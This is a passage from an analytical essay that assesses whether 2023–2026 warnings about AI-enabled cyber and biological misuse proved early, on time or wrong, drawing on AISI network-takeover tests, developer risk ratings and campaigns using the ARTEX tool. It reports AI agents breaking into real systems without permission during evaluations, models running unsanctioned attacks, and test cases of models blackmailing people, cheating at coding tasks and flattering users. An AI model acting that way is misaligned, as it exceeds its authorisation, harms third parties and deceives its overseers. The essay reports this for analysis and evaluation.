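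The wording in the table became firmer, as Anthropic's did about biological weapons in the same year. In less than twelve months, OpenAI went from rating a model below High to rating one Critical for the first time. Irregular's later results fit that change. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the success rate on hard challenges against real software and hardware rose from 17 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, although neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

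### Two simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the most informative public tests by anyone outside the AI companies. It builds simulated company networks and lets a model try to take them over without human help. One of these, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and AISI deliberately left a 32-step route through it. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

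AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and nobody planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

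Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds against this network. If its true success rate there were below 78 per cent, the chance of twelve straight successes would be less than 5 per cent. The results are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve attempts were against the same one.

The test had other limits, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and there was no security team to notice and stop them. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold inside the network. But the models had no internet access or passwords, and AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Some news reports compared the model's fastest run, which took just over five hours, with the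 institute's five months of work, but the institute spent those months building the network, not breaking into it.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first rate means nearly a threefold increase and the second almost a sixfold one. AISI had underestimated the pace of progress, as had the virologists who expected AI to take until after 2030 to match them.

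These results bear on the NCSC's May 2025 judgement about fully automated attacks but don't settle it. A model with its safeguards off has now carried out something close to such an attack in a laboratory. However, the NCSC was forecasting what attackers would do, and no public case shows an attacker setting a goal and leaving a model to do everything else.

### Agents that attacked without permission

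In 2026 AI agents also got into real systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security evaluation. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems in evaluations that summer. In most of these cases the models relied on simple methods, such as using exposed passwords. AISI published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour in one of its own routine tests. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

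These incidents should not be counted as misuse, because the people in charge were trying to measure or contain the models. A critic could fairly answer that the victim doesn't care whether a hacker or an escaped test caused the damage. But the warnings of 2022 to 2024 discussed here were about people using AI to do harm on purpose, so they shouldn't get credit for accidents.

The incidents provide some evidence about capability, since the targets were real systems that had not been built to be attacked. But the methods were mostly basic, so the incidents are better evidence of how poorly many real systems are protected than of the limits of the models.

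### The attacks of autumn 2026

Public evidence of criminals and spies using AI agents on a large scale dates mostly from the second half of 2026. Much of it concerns ARTEX, a free tool for testing a network's defences, which appeared in July. The user sets a goal, and an AI model plans the steps, runs the hacking tools, reads the results and decides what to try next. The FBI traced malicious use to at least August. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the code-sharing site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. A search found 8,427 publicly exposed control panels for the tool, 90 per cent of which first appeared after the removal. Not all belong to attackers, because researchers and professional testers also use ARTEX.

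On 24 November, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin, the agency found that the tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run. They are noisy and so fairly easy to detect, at least for now. None of the weaknesses they exploit is new, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

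Only three weeks earlier, Horne had launched the agency's annual report by warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, while officials said they had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found. Both statements can be true, because AI-assisted attacks can rise sharply from a low base while the total barely changes. The agency may also have received more reports in those three weeks.

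On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. It described "a broader shift toward SI-driven, largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). SI stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now use to mean AI, and the term doesn't indicate how capable these tools are. The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

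The US cyber agency CISA was a little more specific that week, saying it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. But it gave no count and did not separate failed attempts from break-ins.

The companies that track hackers have published better numbers, as The Hacker News reports.

| Campaign | Reported by | Targets | Known result |
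|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, September 2025 | Anthropic | About 30 organisations | "A handful" of break-ins |
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, reported October 2026 | Microsoft | Sign-in attempts at more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts | In several attacks, high-level access in under three hours |
| Vapor Panda, a group based in China, October 2026 | CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries | Malware planted at nine |

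Vapor Panda planted malware at fewer than 5 per cent of its targets, a lower rate than in the 2025 campaign if "a handful" meant four or five. The comparison is rough because the companies measured success differently, but it suggests that AI's main effect so far has been to let attackers try many more targets, most of which withstand the attack. People still chose the targets and supervised the work in the campaigns documented so far, so these can be called "largely automated" but not "autonomous".

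### How well "not yet" fits

If the early warnings failed to come true only because models weren't capable enough, misuse should increase once they are. That is roughly what happened in cyber. In 2024 models could help with phishing emails and little else that mattered. In late 2025 one group got a commercial model to do most of the work of an espionage campaign, though the model made many errors. By the autumn of 2026 several groups were doing something similar with a free tool, and agencies in two countries were responding to the results. No other kind of misuse that the early warnings described has followed so clear a sequence.

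Hacking suits this kind of test because it needs no laboratory, supplies or manual skill, so a model that can do the computer work can do nearly all of an attack. There are also many attackers, and they try constantly, unlike people who want to cause an epidemic. When models get better at hacking, the results can show up within months.

The detailed timing also fits, though the evidence is thin. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best ones at cyber tasks by six to ten months, and the gap has since narrowed. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, so even at the 2025 lag, open-weight models of about that strength would have appeared between August and December. The FBI dates malicious use of ARTEX to August at the latest, and the NCSC dates its rise from September. But ARTEX came out in July, and a convenient free tool might have caused the same rise even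 with weaker models. Some attackers also bought illicit access to commercial models, so for them there was no lag.

The NCSC wrote that the tools give attackers "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker already had, but in the same post credited the tools with "an uplift in capability". The two statements are consistent if the new capability is speed and low cost. CISA similarly finds that the tools change the pace of attacks but not the techniques. Speed and low cost are what mattered for warnings that AI would increase the number of attacks, and "not yet" was a fair verdict on those warnings until about the middle of 2026. The verdict on warnings about new kinds of weapon is still "not yet" at best.

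Jason Matheny's warning to the Senate in April 2023 belongs to the second kind. He worried about AI being applied to cyber weapons for which there are no reliable defences. Reliable defences do exist against the attacks that the NCSC saw in late 2026, but many victims had neglected them. Zero Energy is more troubling for his critics, because it followed many of those defensive practices and the two Astra models still got in every time. A live security team might have stopped them. AISI plans further tests from different starting points.

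The harm so far falls well short of the worst warnings. The known results are theft, espionage and some planted malware, including an attack on the European Commission that attackers reportedly carried out with ARTEX. Investigators have not publicly blamed any deaths, or any long failure of power, water or hospitals, on AI-assisted hacking. Widespread outages hit American services in the weeks before the FBI's notice, but officials attributed most of them to technical faults, according to Skinner. Of the affected agencies Skinner names, only the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident. In November the NCSC still expected AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within the next two years, according to the headline of its *Cyber chief*. The FBI's notice concerns organisations in infrastructure sectors, and an attack on one of these, such as the theft of a power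 company's emails, need not disrupt the service it provides.

Safeguards may explain part of this gap. OpenAI offers the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to vetted security users, and attackers mostly use weaker models. That protection lasts only until someone releases an open-weight model of similar strength. If open models still lag by as much as they did in 2025, one would arrive between about spring and summer 2027, although AISI cautions that past gaps don't predict whether open models will keep up with the latest jumps.

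## How the cases compare: early, on time, late or wrong

By the autumn of 2026 hackers were using AI agents against hundreds of organisations, while nobody had publicly traced a biological attack to AI. The best common reference point available for comparing warnings across the two fields is the date when a developer or evaluator judged that AI had, or was close to having, the ability a warning described.

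For hacking, that date is known fairly precisely. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model would have Critical cyber ability. Twenty-five days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it wrote that the model met the Critical threshold.

For biology, the companies' wording has gone back and forth. According to Transformer, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices in February 2025, treated ChatGPT agent as past that line in July, and then described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" in December. Even the firmest judgement, which Anthropic made in September 2026, is still largely a precaution. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. But in the detailed section it writes that it is "difficult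 to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier, weaker models as past it.

In the table, a warning is early if the ability came later than the warning implied, and late if the ability came sooner.

| Warning or forecast | Horizon | Ability judged near or present | Judge | Harm by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
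| Matheny, April 2023: AI cyber weapons without reliable defences | None | September 2026 | OpenAI | Not as described; known attacks use familiar weaknesses | Not yet, at best |
| Soice and colleagues, June 2023; Russell and Bengio, July 2023: chatbots already help people misuse biology | Already happening | No large effect in tests published in January 2024; treated as able to help novices in June 2026 | RAND and OpenAI; then Anthropic | None known | Early |
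| Amodei, July 2023: AI may supply the missing steps of a biological attack | July 2025 to July 2026 | Not ruled out, May to August 2025; treated as able to help novices, June 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google; then Anthropic | None known | Roughly on time for classifications, unsettled for practical help |
| Gopal and colleagues, October 2023: future open models will be too dangerous to release | None | December 2025 | Brent and McKelvey | None known | No date to judge by |
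| UK government, October 2023: fully automated hacking is unlikely | By 2025 | December 2026, on a simulated network | AISI | None by the deadline | Right |
| NCSC, January 2024: AI will increase attacks, but advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 | Two years | In use already; AI-run campaign in September 2025 | NCSC; Anthropic | Partly, though nobody can isolate AI's share | About right, but hard to test |
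| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, winter 2024–25: AI will match a top virology team | After 2030 | April 2025 | The institute and SecureBio | Forecast concerned 2028 | Late by about five years or more |
| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely | To 2027 | December 2026, on a simulated network | AISI | Partly: largely automated theft and espionage | Open, but looks too cautious |
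| OpenAI, November 2025: its models will reach High in cybersecurity | "Near future" | February 2026 | OpenAI | Partly, from autumn 2026 | On time |

### Early about people, late about models

How early the warnings about 2023 chatbots were depends on which later event they are compared with. They came about two years before Anthropic first used ASL-3 and three years before it decided to treat Mythos 5 as able to help novices. The gap is longer still if the event is AI clearly raising the rate at which beginners finish difficult laboratory work, which nobody has yet shown.

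Amodei's dated forecast did better, and one more judgement came within the period he forecast. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published on 9 June, that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Amodei had told the senators that AI could widen the range of people able to mount an attack, and well-resourced groups were the most likely to have that ability already.

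Where official cyber forecasts were wrong, they underestimated AI's progress. The NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, but within nineteen months of that forecast two models had taken over a hardened test network without help. AISI also shortened its estimate of the doubling time for AI cyber skills.

Forecasters mostly underestimated how quickly models would improve and overestimated how quickly people would benefit from them. The virology experts expected models to reach a test score years later than they did, and a later panel expected about five times as many novices to finish laboratory tasks with AI as actually did. A misuse warning combines both kinds of forecast, so a single warning can contain both errors.

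None of the warnings in the table counts as plainly wrong, meaning that the ability arrived but the predicted effect did not follow. Most of the biology warnings were about AI giving novices practical help, and nobody has established that it can. In hacking, some of the predicted effect did follow. Vicens and Baptista (2026) report another case, a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign against Ukraine, in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*.

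The "None known" entry for biology is weaker than it looks. Before Anthropic published its five cases in September 2026, no company had reported biological misuse of its own platform, as far as Anthropic knew, so earlier attempts may have gone unreported. The five cases don't count as harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody can determine from them how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons programme.

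### Why hacking came first

Testing a model's hacking ability is quick and easy to repeat. AISI let GPT-6.2 Astra attack its network a dozen times, while Active Site needed more than a year for a single laboratory trial. This difference is probably the main reason OpenAI could move from "cannot rule out" to a firm judgement on hacking within a month, while developers have been unsure since February 2025 whether their models cross the biological threshold.

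A criminal with a better model can also try it the same afternoon on hundreds of organisations, and loses almost nothing if an attempt fails. Anthropic's September account of misuse describes attackers working faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, as a larger danger than AI writing exploits in bulk. Cybersecurity therefore has what Steph Batalis, speaking to Transformer, called a "huge sample size" of successful and failed attacks, which biology lacks.

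A would-be bioterrorist has to obtain materials, grow a pathogen, and release it so that it spreads. Even people who manage the laboratory work can fail at the release. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and attacked the Tokyo subway with it in 1995. Its members had planned to spray the sarin as a fine mist, which could have killed hundreds or thousands, but they instead punctured plastic bags of it with umbrella tips and killed 14.

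That example also shows a limit to the argument that biology requires hands-on skill. The cult failed partly because it planned poorly, and planning is what models do best. Anthropic reports that expert reviewers found Mythos 5.1 very strong at logistics and operational tradecraft. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse takes only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The 2025 trial supports them on single skills such as growing cells, but much less on whole projects, which few novices finished. Laboratory work looks like a real obstacle that may shrink as models get better at coaching.

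Better coaching wouldn't make many more people want to cause an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated a 0.15 per cent yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group starts one. He estimated that this would rise to about 1 per cent if AI enabled a further tenth of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped with satisfactory attack plans. The number of people able to engineer a virus would rise about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk only about sevenfold, because he assumes that trained biologists are the most likely to try. These are rough guesses, and his range for the higher figure is 0.15 to 13 per cent.

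Even so, they show that a quiet period can be weak evidence. The world would need about 80 years without such an epidemic before the record favoured the lower figure by even two to one, whereas a single quiet year in hacking would be informative.

### Weak points in the comparison

The warnings in the table may not be typical, because they are ones that people remember or can check. Vivid warnings about mass death get repeated, but they are the least likely to come true in any given year, so the table makes warners as a group look less accurate about harm than they were. Matheny also warned about disinformation in 2023, and Anthropic's account of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 has chapters on influence operations, surveillance and scams as well as on hacking and biology. A sample that included disinformation, surveillance and scams would contain more harm claims that came at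 least partly true.

Selection can also make the warners look more accurate than they were. People quote Amodei's forecast partly because its dates turned out to be interesting, and a forecaster who named 2024 would be easy to forget. The table also leaves out older alarms. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar in which experts gave a 50 per cent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Two decades later, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the one of 2001. These omissions don't change the verdicts on individual warnings, but they mean the table can't show what share of AI warnings come true.

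A bigger problem, mainly for biology, is that developers judge whether their own models have crossed the thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision that its newest model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but called such assessments "a function of vibes" and asked what score would have changed the answer. The expert panels can be tiny. Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third scored it zero.

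Outside testers can check part of this. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's model scored about 61 per cent on the virology test, nearly three times the expert average, although SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in biology. SecureBio also found a problem that OpenAI had missed. An early version with its separate filters off refused only 2.1 per cent of requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders, and OpenAI then supplied one that refused them all. Outsiders can therefore confirm that models have the knowledge, but the "on time" verdict depends mostly on developers' own claims about whether that knowledge significantly helps a novice. The cyber verdicts are better supported, because AISI and the attackers themselves have supplied evidence that no developer controls.

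A forecast can also be right by luck. If ten people each independently picked a year at random from the next ten, the chance that at least one was right would be about 65 per cent. Few people named dates for AI misuse, so this matters less here, but the event has several possible dates. If Amodei had said one to two years, he could have cited the precautions of May and July 2025, and if he had said three to four, he could have cited Anthropic's wording of September 2026. His forecast was therefore more accurate than "never" or "in a decade or more", but the evidence can't show that it was more accurate than a slightly shorter or longer one.

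### Premature or wrong, on the same evidence

Someone who thinks the biological warnings were premature can argue as follows. The chatbots of 2023 were weak, but test scores rose faster than experts expected, and developers began taking precautions at about the time Amodei had named. In hacking, which requires no physical work, misuse grew within months of models gaining the ability. The failures in the 2025 laboratory trial came partly from the models' bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The strongest models also have safeguards. Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic published in September involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Would-be attackers have therefore barely had a chance to use the ability that the warnings described.

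Those who think the warnings were wrong can reply that they were mostly about people without training, while the evidence keeps pointing to professionals. Novices with 2025 models did no better overall at lab work. A year later, Anthropic's testers found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while those who didn't carried them forward. All five biological cases involved working scientists. If novices are held back by a lack of judgement, or have no wish to kill thousands of people, the warnings were wrong rather than early. Even in hacking, attackers have used AI to carry out familiar attacks faster.

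"Premature" describes the warnings about models' knowledge better than "wrong" does, because models now clearly have that knowledge. The 2025 trial suggests that the warnings about novices doing lab work were wrong, but the reanalysis of its transcripts weakens that conclusion, so the question remains unsettled.

The two sides disagree about what beginners could do with the models of late 2026, with the filters off and a laboratory available. A repeat of Active Site's trial would give direct evidence on that. They also disagree about whether the few people who want to cause mass death have been short of knowledge. Epidemics are too rare to provide an answer, but foiled plots and seized chat logs might, especially once anyone can download a model as strong as Mythos 5. The warnings were premature if such people then start making progress with biology, and wrong about them if they keep choosing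 guns.

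## How "not yet" can make a warning impossible to refute

If would-be mass killers keep choosing guns, someone who believes the warnings about biological attacks can reply that the killers haven't turned to AI yet. That reply works as well in 2047 as in 2027, because the passage of time can't refute a warning with no deadline.

### Ravens, stars and soothsayers

The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that one white raven refutes "all ravens are black", but no observation can refute "there are white ravens", because nobody can search every place at every time. "Someone will one day use AI to cause an epidemic" has the same form. Such an epidemic would prove it true, but no number of quiet years can prove it false. Adding "by the end of 2028" would make the warning refutable, because it limits the search to a few years that anyone can check once they are over.

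Vagueness protects a prediction from refutation just as well. Popper (1957), in *Science*, called it "a typical soothsayer's trick" to predict things so loosely that the predictions can hardly fail. He contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that stars near the sun would look slightly out of place during an eclipse. If the astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1919 had found no shift, the theory would have been refuted.

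Popper also described how people keep a theory alive after it fails. Early Marxists made testable predictions about the coming revolution, and when these proved false, their followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. The psychologist Alfred Adler didn't need to reinterpret anything. In 1919 Popper told him about a case that didn't seem to fit his theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler explained it at once without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the new case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. Someone who counts every ambiguous AI incident as further proof of a warning is doing what Adler did.

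Popper did allow that an open-ended claim can become testable when it belongs to a larger theory. "There is an element with atomic number 72" sounds as hard to refute as the claim about ravens, and chemists searched for the element in vain until Niels Bohr used his theory to predict several of its properties. They then knew what to look for and found hafnium. An undated misuse warning can become testable in the same way if the speaker says what people should see before the misuse happens.

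### What experts say after a miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and economics for almost 20 years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For each question, the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. They typically had doctorates and averaged 12 years in their fields. They beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but barely beat a rule of giving every outcome a one-in-three chance. Neither long experience nor forecasting in their own speciality helped much.

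Tetlock also looked at how experts defended failed forecasts. Some said they were only "off on timing" and the event was still coming. Others said they were "almost right" because it had nearly happened. For example, anyone who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.

Either defence can be true, and the Quebec vote was close. But it is suspicious that experts whose forecasts came true rarely volunteered that they had almost been wrong, since close calls should be about as common among lucky successes as among unlucky failures.

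Tetlock measured this reluctance. He asked experts how likely each outcome would be if their own view of a situation was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. He could then use the rules of probability to calculate how much a surprise should reduce their confidence in their own view. The experts he called foxes, who draw on many small ideas, made about 59 per cent of the change that their own answers required. The hedgehogs, who apply one big idea everywhere, made 19 per cent of it, and in some of the exercises they became more confident after being surprised. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had, which left them with less reason to change their minds.

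People have used both defences in the argument about AI. In 2025, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. A reader who counts that phrase as proof that a warning came true is making the "almost right" defence for whoever gave the warning.

### The doctor's warnings

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the best case for forgiving early warnings, arguing that anyone who warns before an event, as a careful person should, will look wrong until it happens. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), an audio version of his blog, gives the example of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, and the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

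Suppose, for illustration, that the doctor thinks the fatal dose is equally likely to lie in any of five ranges: up to 100 mg, 100 to 250, 250 to 500, 500 to 1,000, and above 1,000. The first dose, 100 mg, then has a 20 per cent chance of killing the patient. Each dose the patient survives rules out one range, so the risk rises to 25 per cent at 250 mg, 33 per cent at 500 mg and 50 per cent at 1,000 mg. The risk is therefore highest after the patient has survived three doses, when the doctor's record looks worst.

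Alexander concludes that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" is not a failed prediction. That seems right, as long as the speaker really said "maybe", but the argument also assumes that the thing will happen eventually. Doctors know from long experience that practically any drug kills at some dose. Alexander also discusses Fidel Castro, whose death people expected for years before he died in 2016. Those early expectations were no evidence that he was immortal, since everyone dies. But the two sides dispute whether AI will ever enable novices to cause an epidemic, and there is no comparable record of past cases to settle the question. A doctor who gave the same warning about a harmless herbal tea could repeat it for decades without being refuted.

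How soon such a doctor should start to doubt depends on how much time the doctor originally allowed. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that an event will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, each equally likely. After 500 days without it, that person should still be 98 per cent sure, and after 900 days about 91 per cent sure. After 990 days, confidence should have fallen to about half. So Alexander is right that early misses mean little to someone with a strong independent reason to expect the event. The misses mean a great deal once most of the allowed time has passed, but nobody can tell when that happens if the person never said how much time they allowed.

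### A 60 per cent forecast after one quiet year

Suppose someone warns that an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening within three years, with 20 per cent in each year. That leaves a 40 per cent chance that it happens later or never. If the first year passes without the event, that year's 20 per cent is ruled out. The next two years account for 40 of the remaining 80 percentage points, so the chance of the event happening within the original three years falls to 50 per cent.

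| Quiet years so far | Chance of the event in the coming year | Chance of the event before the original deadline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% |
| One | 25% | 50% |
| Two | 33% | 33% |
| Three | Not covered by the forecast | 0% |

The middle column rises for the same reason the doctor's patient was in growing danger, and the right-hand column falls because time is running out. Someone who warns only of the growing danger and a critic who mentions only the shrinking total are both reading the same forecast correctly.

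After two quiet years, the warner's estimate should have fallen from 60 per cent to 33. If people revised such estimates as little as Tetlock's experts revised their confidence, foxes would lower theirs only to about 44 per cent and hedgehogs only to about 55.

Warners often repeat "60 per cent within three years" instead, now counting from a later date, which adds a fourth year that the original forecast didn't cover. If a warner originally gave each of the three years a 20 per cent chance, then after one quiet year, repeating 60 per cent fits that view only if they had also given the fourth year an 8 per cent chance, since 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.08 is 60 per cent of the remaining 0.8. If they had given it less, they need new evidence to repeat the figure, such as a trial showing that the newest models help novices more than expected.

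Repeating a forecast of 60 per cent within three years after each miss is consistent only if the forecaster thought from the start that the event was 84 per cent likely within six years and almost 94 per cent likely within nine. Those figures follow from a 60 per cent chance in each three-year period if the event hasn't happened yet. Few people who give a three-year forecast say anything about year nine, so their listeners can't tell whether the repeated figure follows from the old forecast or replaces it. Either way, the misses should count against the forecast. If the 60 per cent figure were sound each time, the event would fail to happen in three successive periods only about 6 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

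### Crying wolf

Critics often say that people who warn about AI have cried wolf. In December 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose told a conference panel that the public was starting to discount the warnings, because companies kept releasing systems and no catastrophe followed. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation had made a similar but narrower complaint about bioweapon warnings that April. Critics also often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back for some months in 2019, partly for fear that people would use it to spread misinformation. The model looks weak beside any chatbot of 2026.

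People who gave these warnings reply that asking for caution isn't the same as predicting disaster. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 while it studied possible misuse, which it could do without thinking misuse was likely. Likewise, people who proposed rules for AI models above a certain size may have set the size too low, but they weren't predicting that every model above it would cause a catastrophe.

This reply is sound. Suppose, in the fable, that losing the flock is twenty times as bad for the villagers as a wasted run up the hill. They should then run whenever the chance of a wolf is above 5 per cent. When the chance is right at that level, nineteen out of twenty alarms will be false even if neither the boy nor the villagers make a mistake. But the boy then has to shout that there might be a wolf, whereas in the fable he falsely shouts that he has seen one.

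By this measure, the charge fits some misuse warnings and not others. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio told the Senate in July 2023 that existing systems could already help people misuse biology, and the trials published six months later found no large effect. Their warning was fairly close to crying wolf. Dario Amodei told the same hearing about a substantial risk in two to three years, which is closer to warning of an approaching danger, although the "likely" in his spoken remarks was stronger than his written wording.

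Critics also tend to treat everyone who warned about AI misuse as one group, so an activist's careless claim about a 2023 model counts against a forecaster who never made it. Defenders do the same when they use Amodei's fairly accurate dates to vindicate people who gave no dates. Few people in this argument have done the work of tracking each person's record separately, but without those records neither side can say whether a particular person has raised false alarms before.

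### Harms too rare for quiet years to test

The arithmetic so far has concerned events the warner considers likely. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's first study put the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best virologists. If someone thinks each figure is equally likely to be the true yearly risk, each year without such an epidemic shifts the odds towards the lower figure by a factor of about 1.012 (0.997 ÷ 0.985). Five such years shift them by about 6 per cent, from 50:50 to roughly 51.5:48.5. A tenfold shift would take about 190 years.

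A single epidemic would shift the odds fivefold towards the higher figure, and it would take about 130 years without one to cancel that out. This calculation assumes that the risk has been constant. If AI only recently gained the relevant ability, the quiet years before that are not evidence against the higher figure.

So neither side should argue from the absence of an AI-assisted epidemic between 2023 and 2026, since one was very unlikely in those years on either estimate. The absence doesn't refute the people who feared an epidemic, and "not yet" doesn't explain anything. The difference between 0.3 and 1.5 per cent depends on what AI can do for an attacker, which researchers can test without waiting for an attack.

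### Mechanize and the demand for earlier predictions

In November 2025, the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, published a sharp complaint about untestable AI warnings, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). It attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI takeover by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that an AI far more capable than people, trained by anything like today's methods, would develop alien goals and kill everyone while pursuing them. Misuse by people is a different subject, but the complaint about method is worth applying to it.

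Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about the weaker systems that people already use. They admit it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof, but if the theory predicts nothing about current systems, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They object in particular to the book's claim that friendly behaviour in today's chatbots shows little about their real motives, because companies trained them to seem friendly. By that reasoning, they argue, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, and nothing the coworker does could remove the suspicion.

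Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases in which current models blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming tasks or flattered users into delusion, and consider them signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues consider the same behaviour all too human. Because both can explain these cases after the event, the cases don't help us choose between the theories. It would have helped if either side had said in advance which kinds of bad behaviour its theory ruled out.

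One answer to Barnett and colleagues is that people can often predict the end of a process without predicting its stages. Anyone can say that high tide will destroy a sandcastle without knowing which tower will fall first. But people are confident about sandcastles because they have seen the sea flatten many of them. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so confidence about what one would do has to come from the theory alone, which is a good reason to want the theory tested somewhere else first.

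A better answer is that the demand applies equally to Barnett and colleagues. They argue that developers can make AI safe by releasing versions and fixing the problems they find, citing the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that method to work until an AI is powerful enough to resist correction, and then to fail. Both sides predict much the same thing up to that point, so the gradual improvement in chatbots doesn't favor either. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the answer, and the essay opens by mentioning critics who say the company's work will destroy the world.

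Misuse warnings are much easier to test than warnings about AI takeover. Researchers can't safely build a superintelligence to see what it does, but they can switch off a model's filters, give it to beginners with harmless materials, and count how many complete the task. People who warn about misuse therefore have far less excuse for not making testable predictions than people who warn about takeover.

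### Four ways to rescue a failed warning

In a stronger version of the earlier example, the invented official says in January 2023 that chatbots will probably enable novices to make a dangerous virus by the end of 2025, and that someone will kill thousands with one. The original version gave this only a one-in-five chance, which would leave less to explain away. In January 2026 a reporter asks the official what happened.

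The official could move the date and say that the virus is coming by 2028. That's fine if the official also admits that the old forecast failed. It's a problem if the new date replaces the old one without comment, which can happen through carelessness. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic dated its July 2023 forecast to "about a year ago", which gave the forecast about three more months without saying so.

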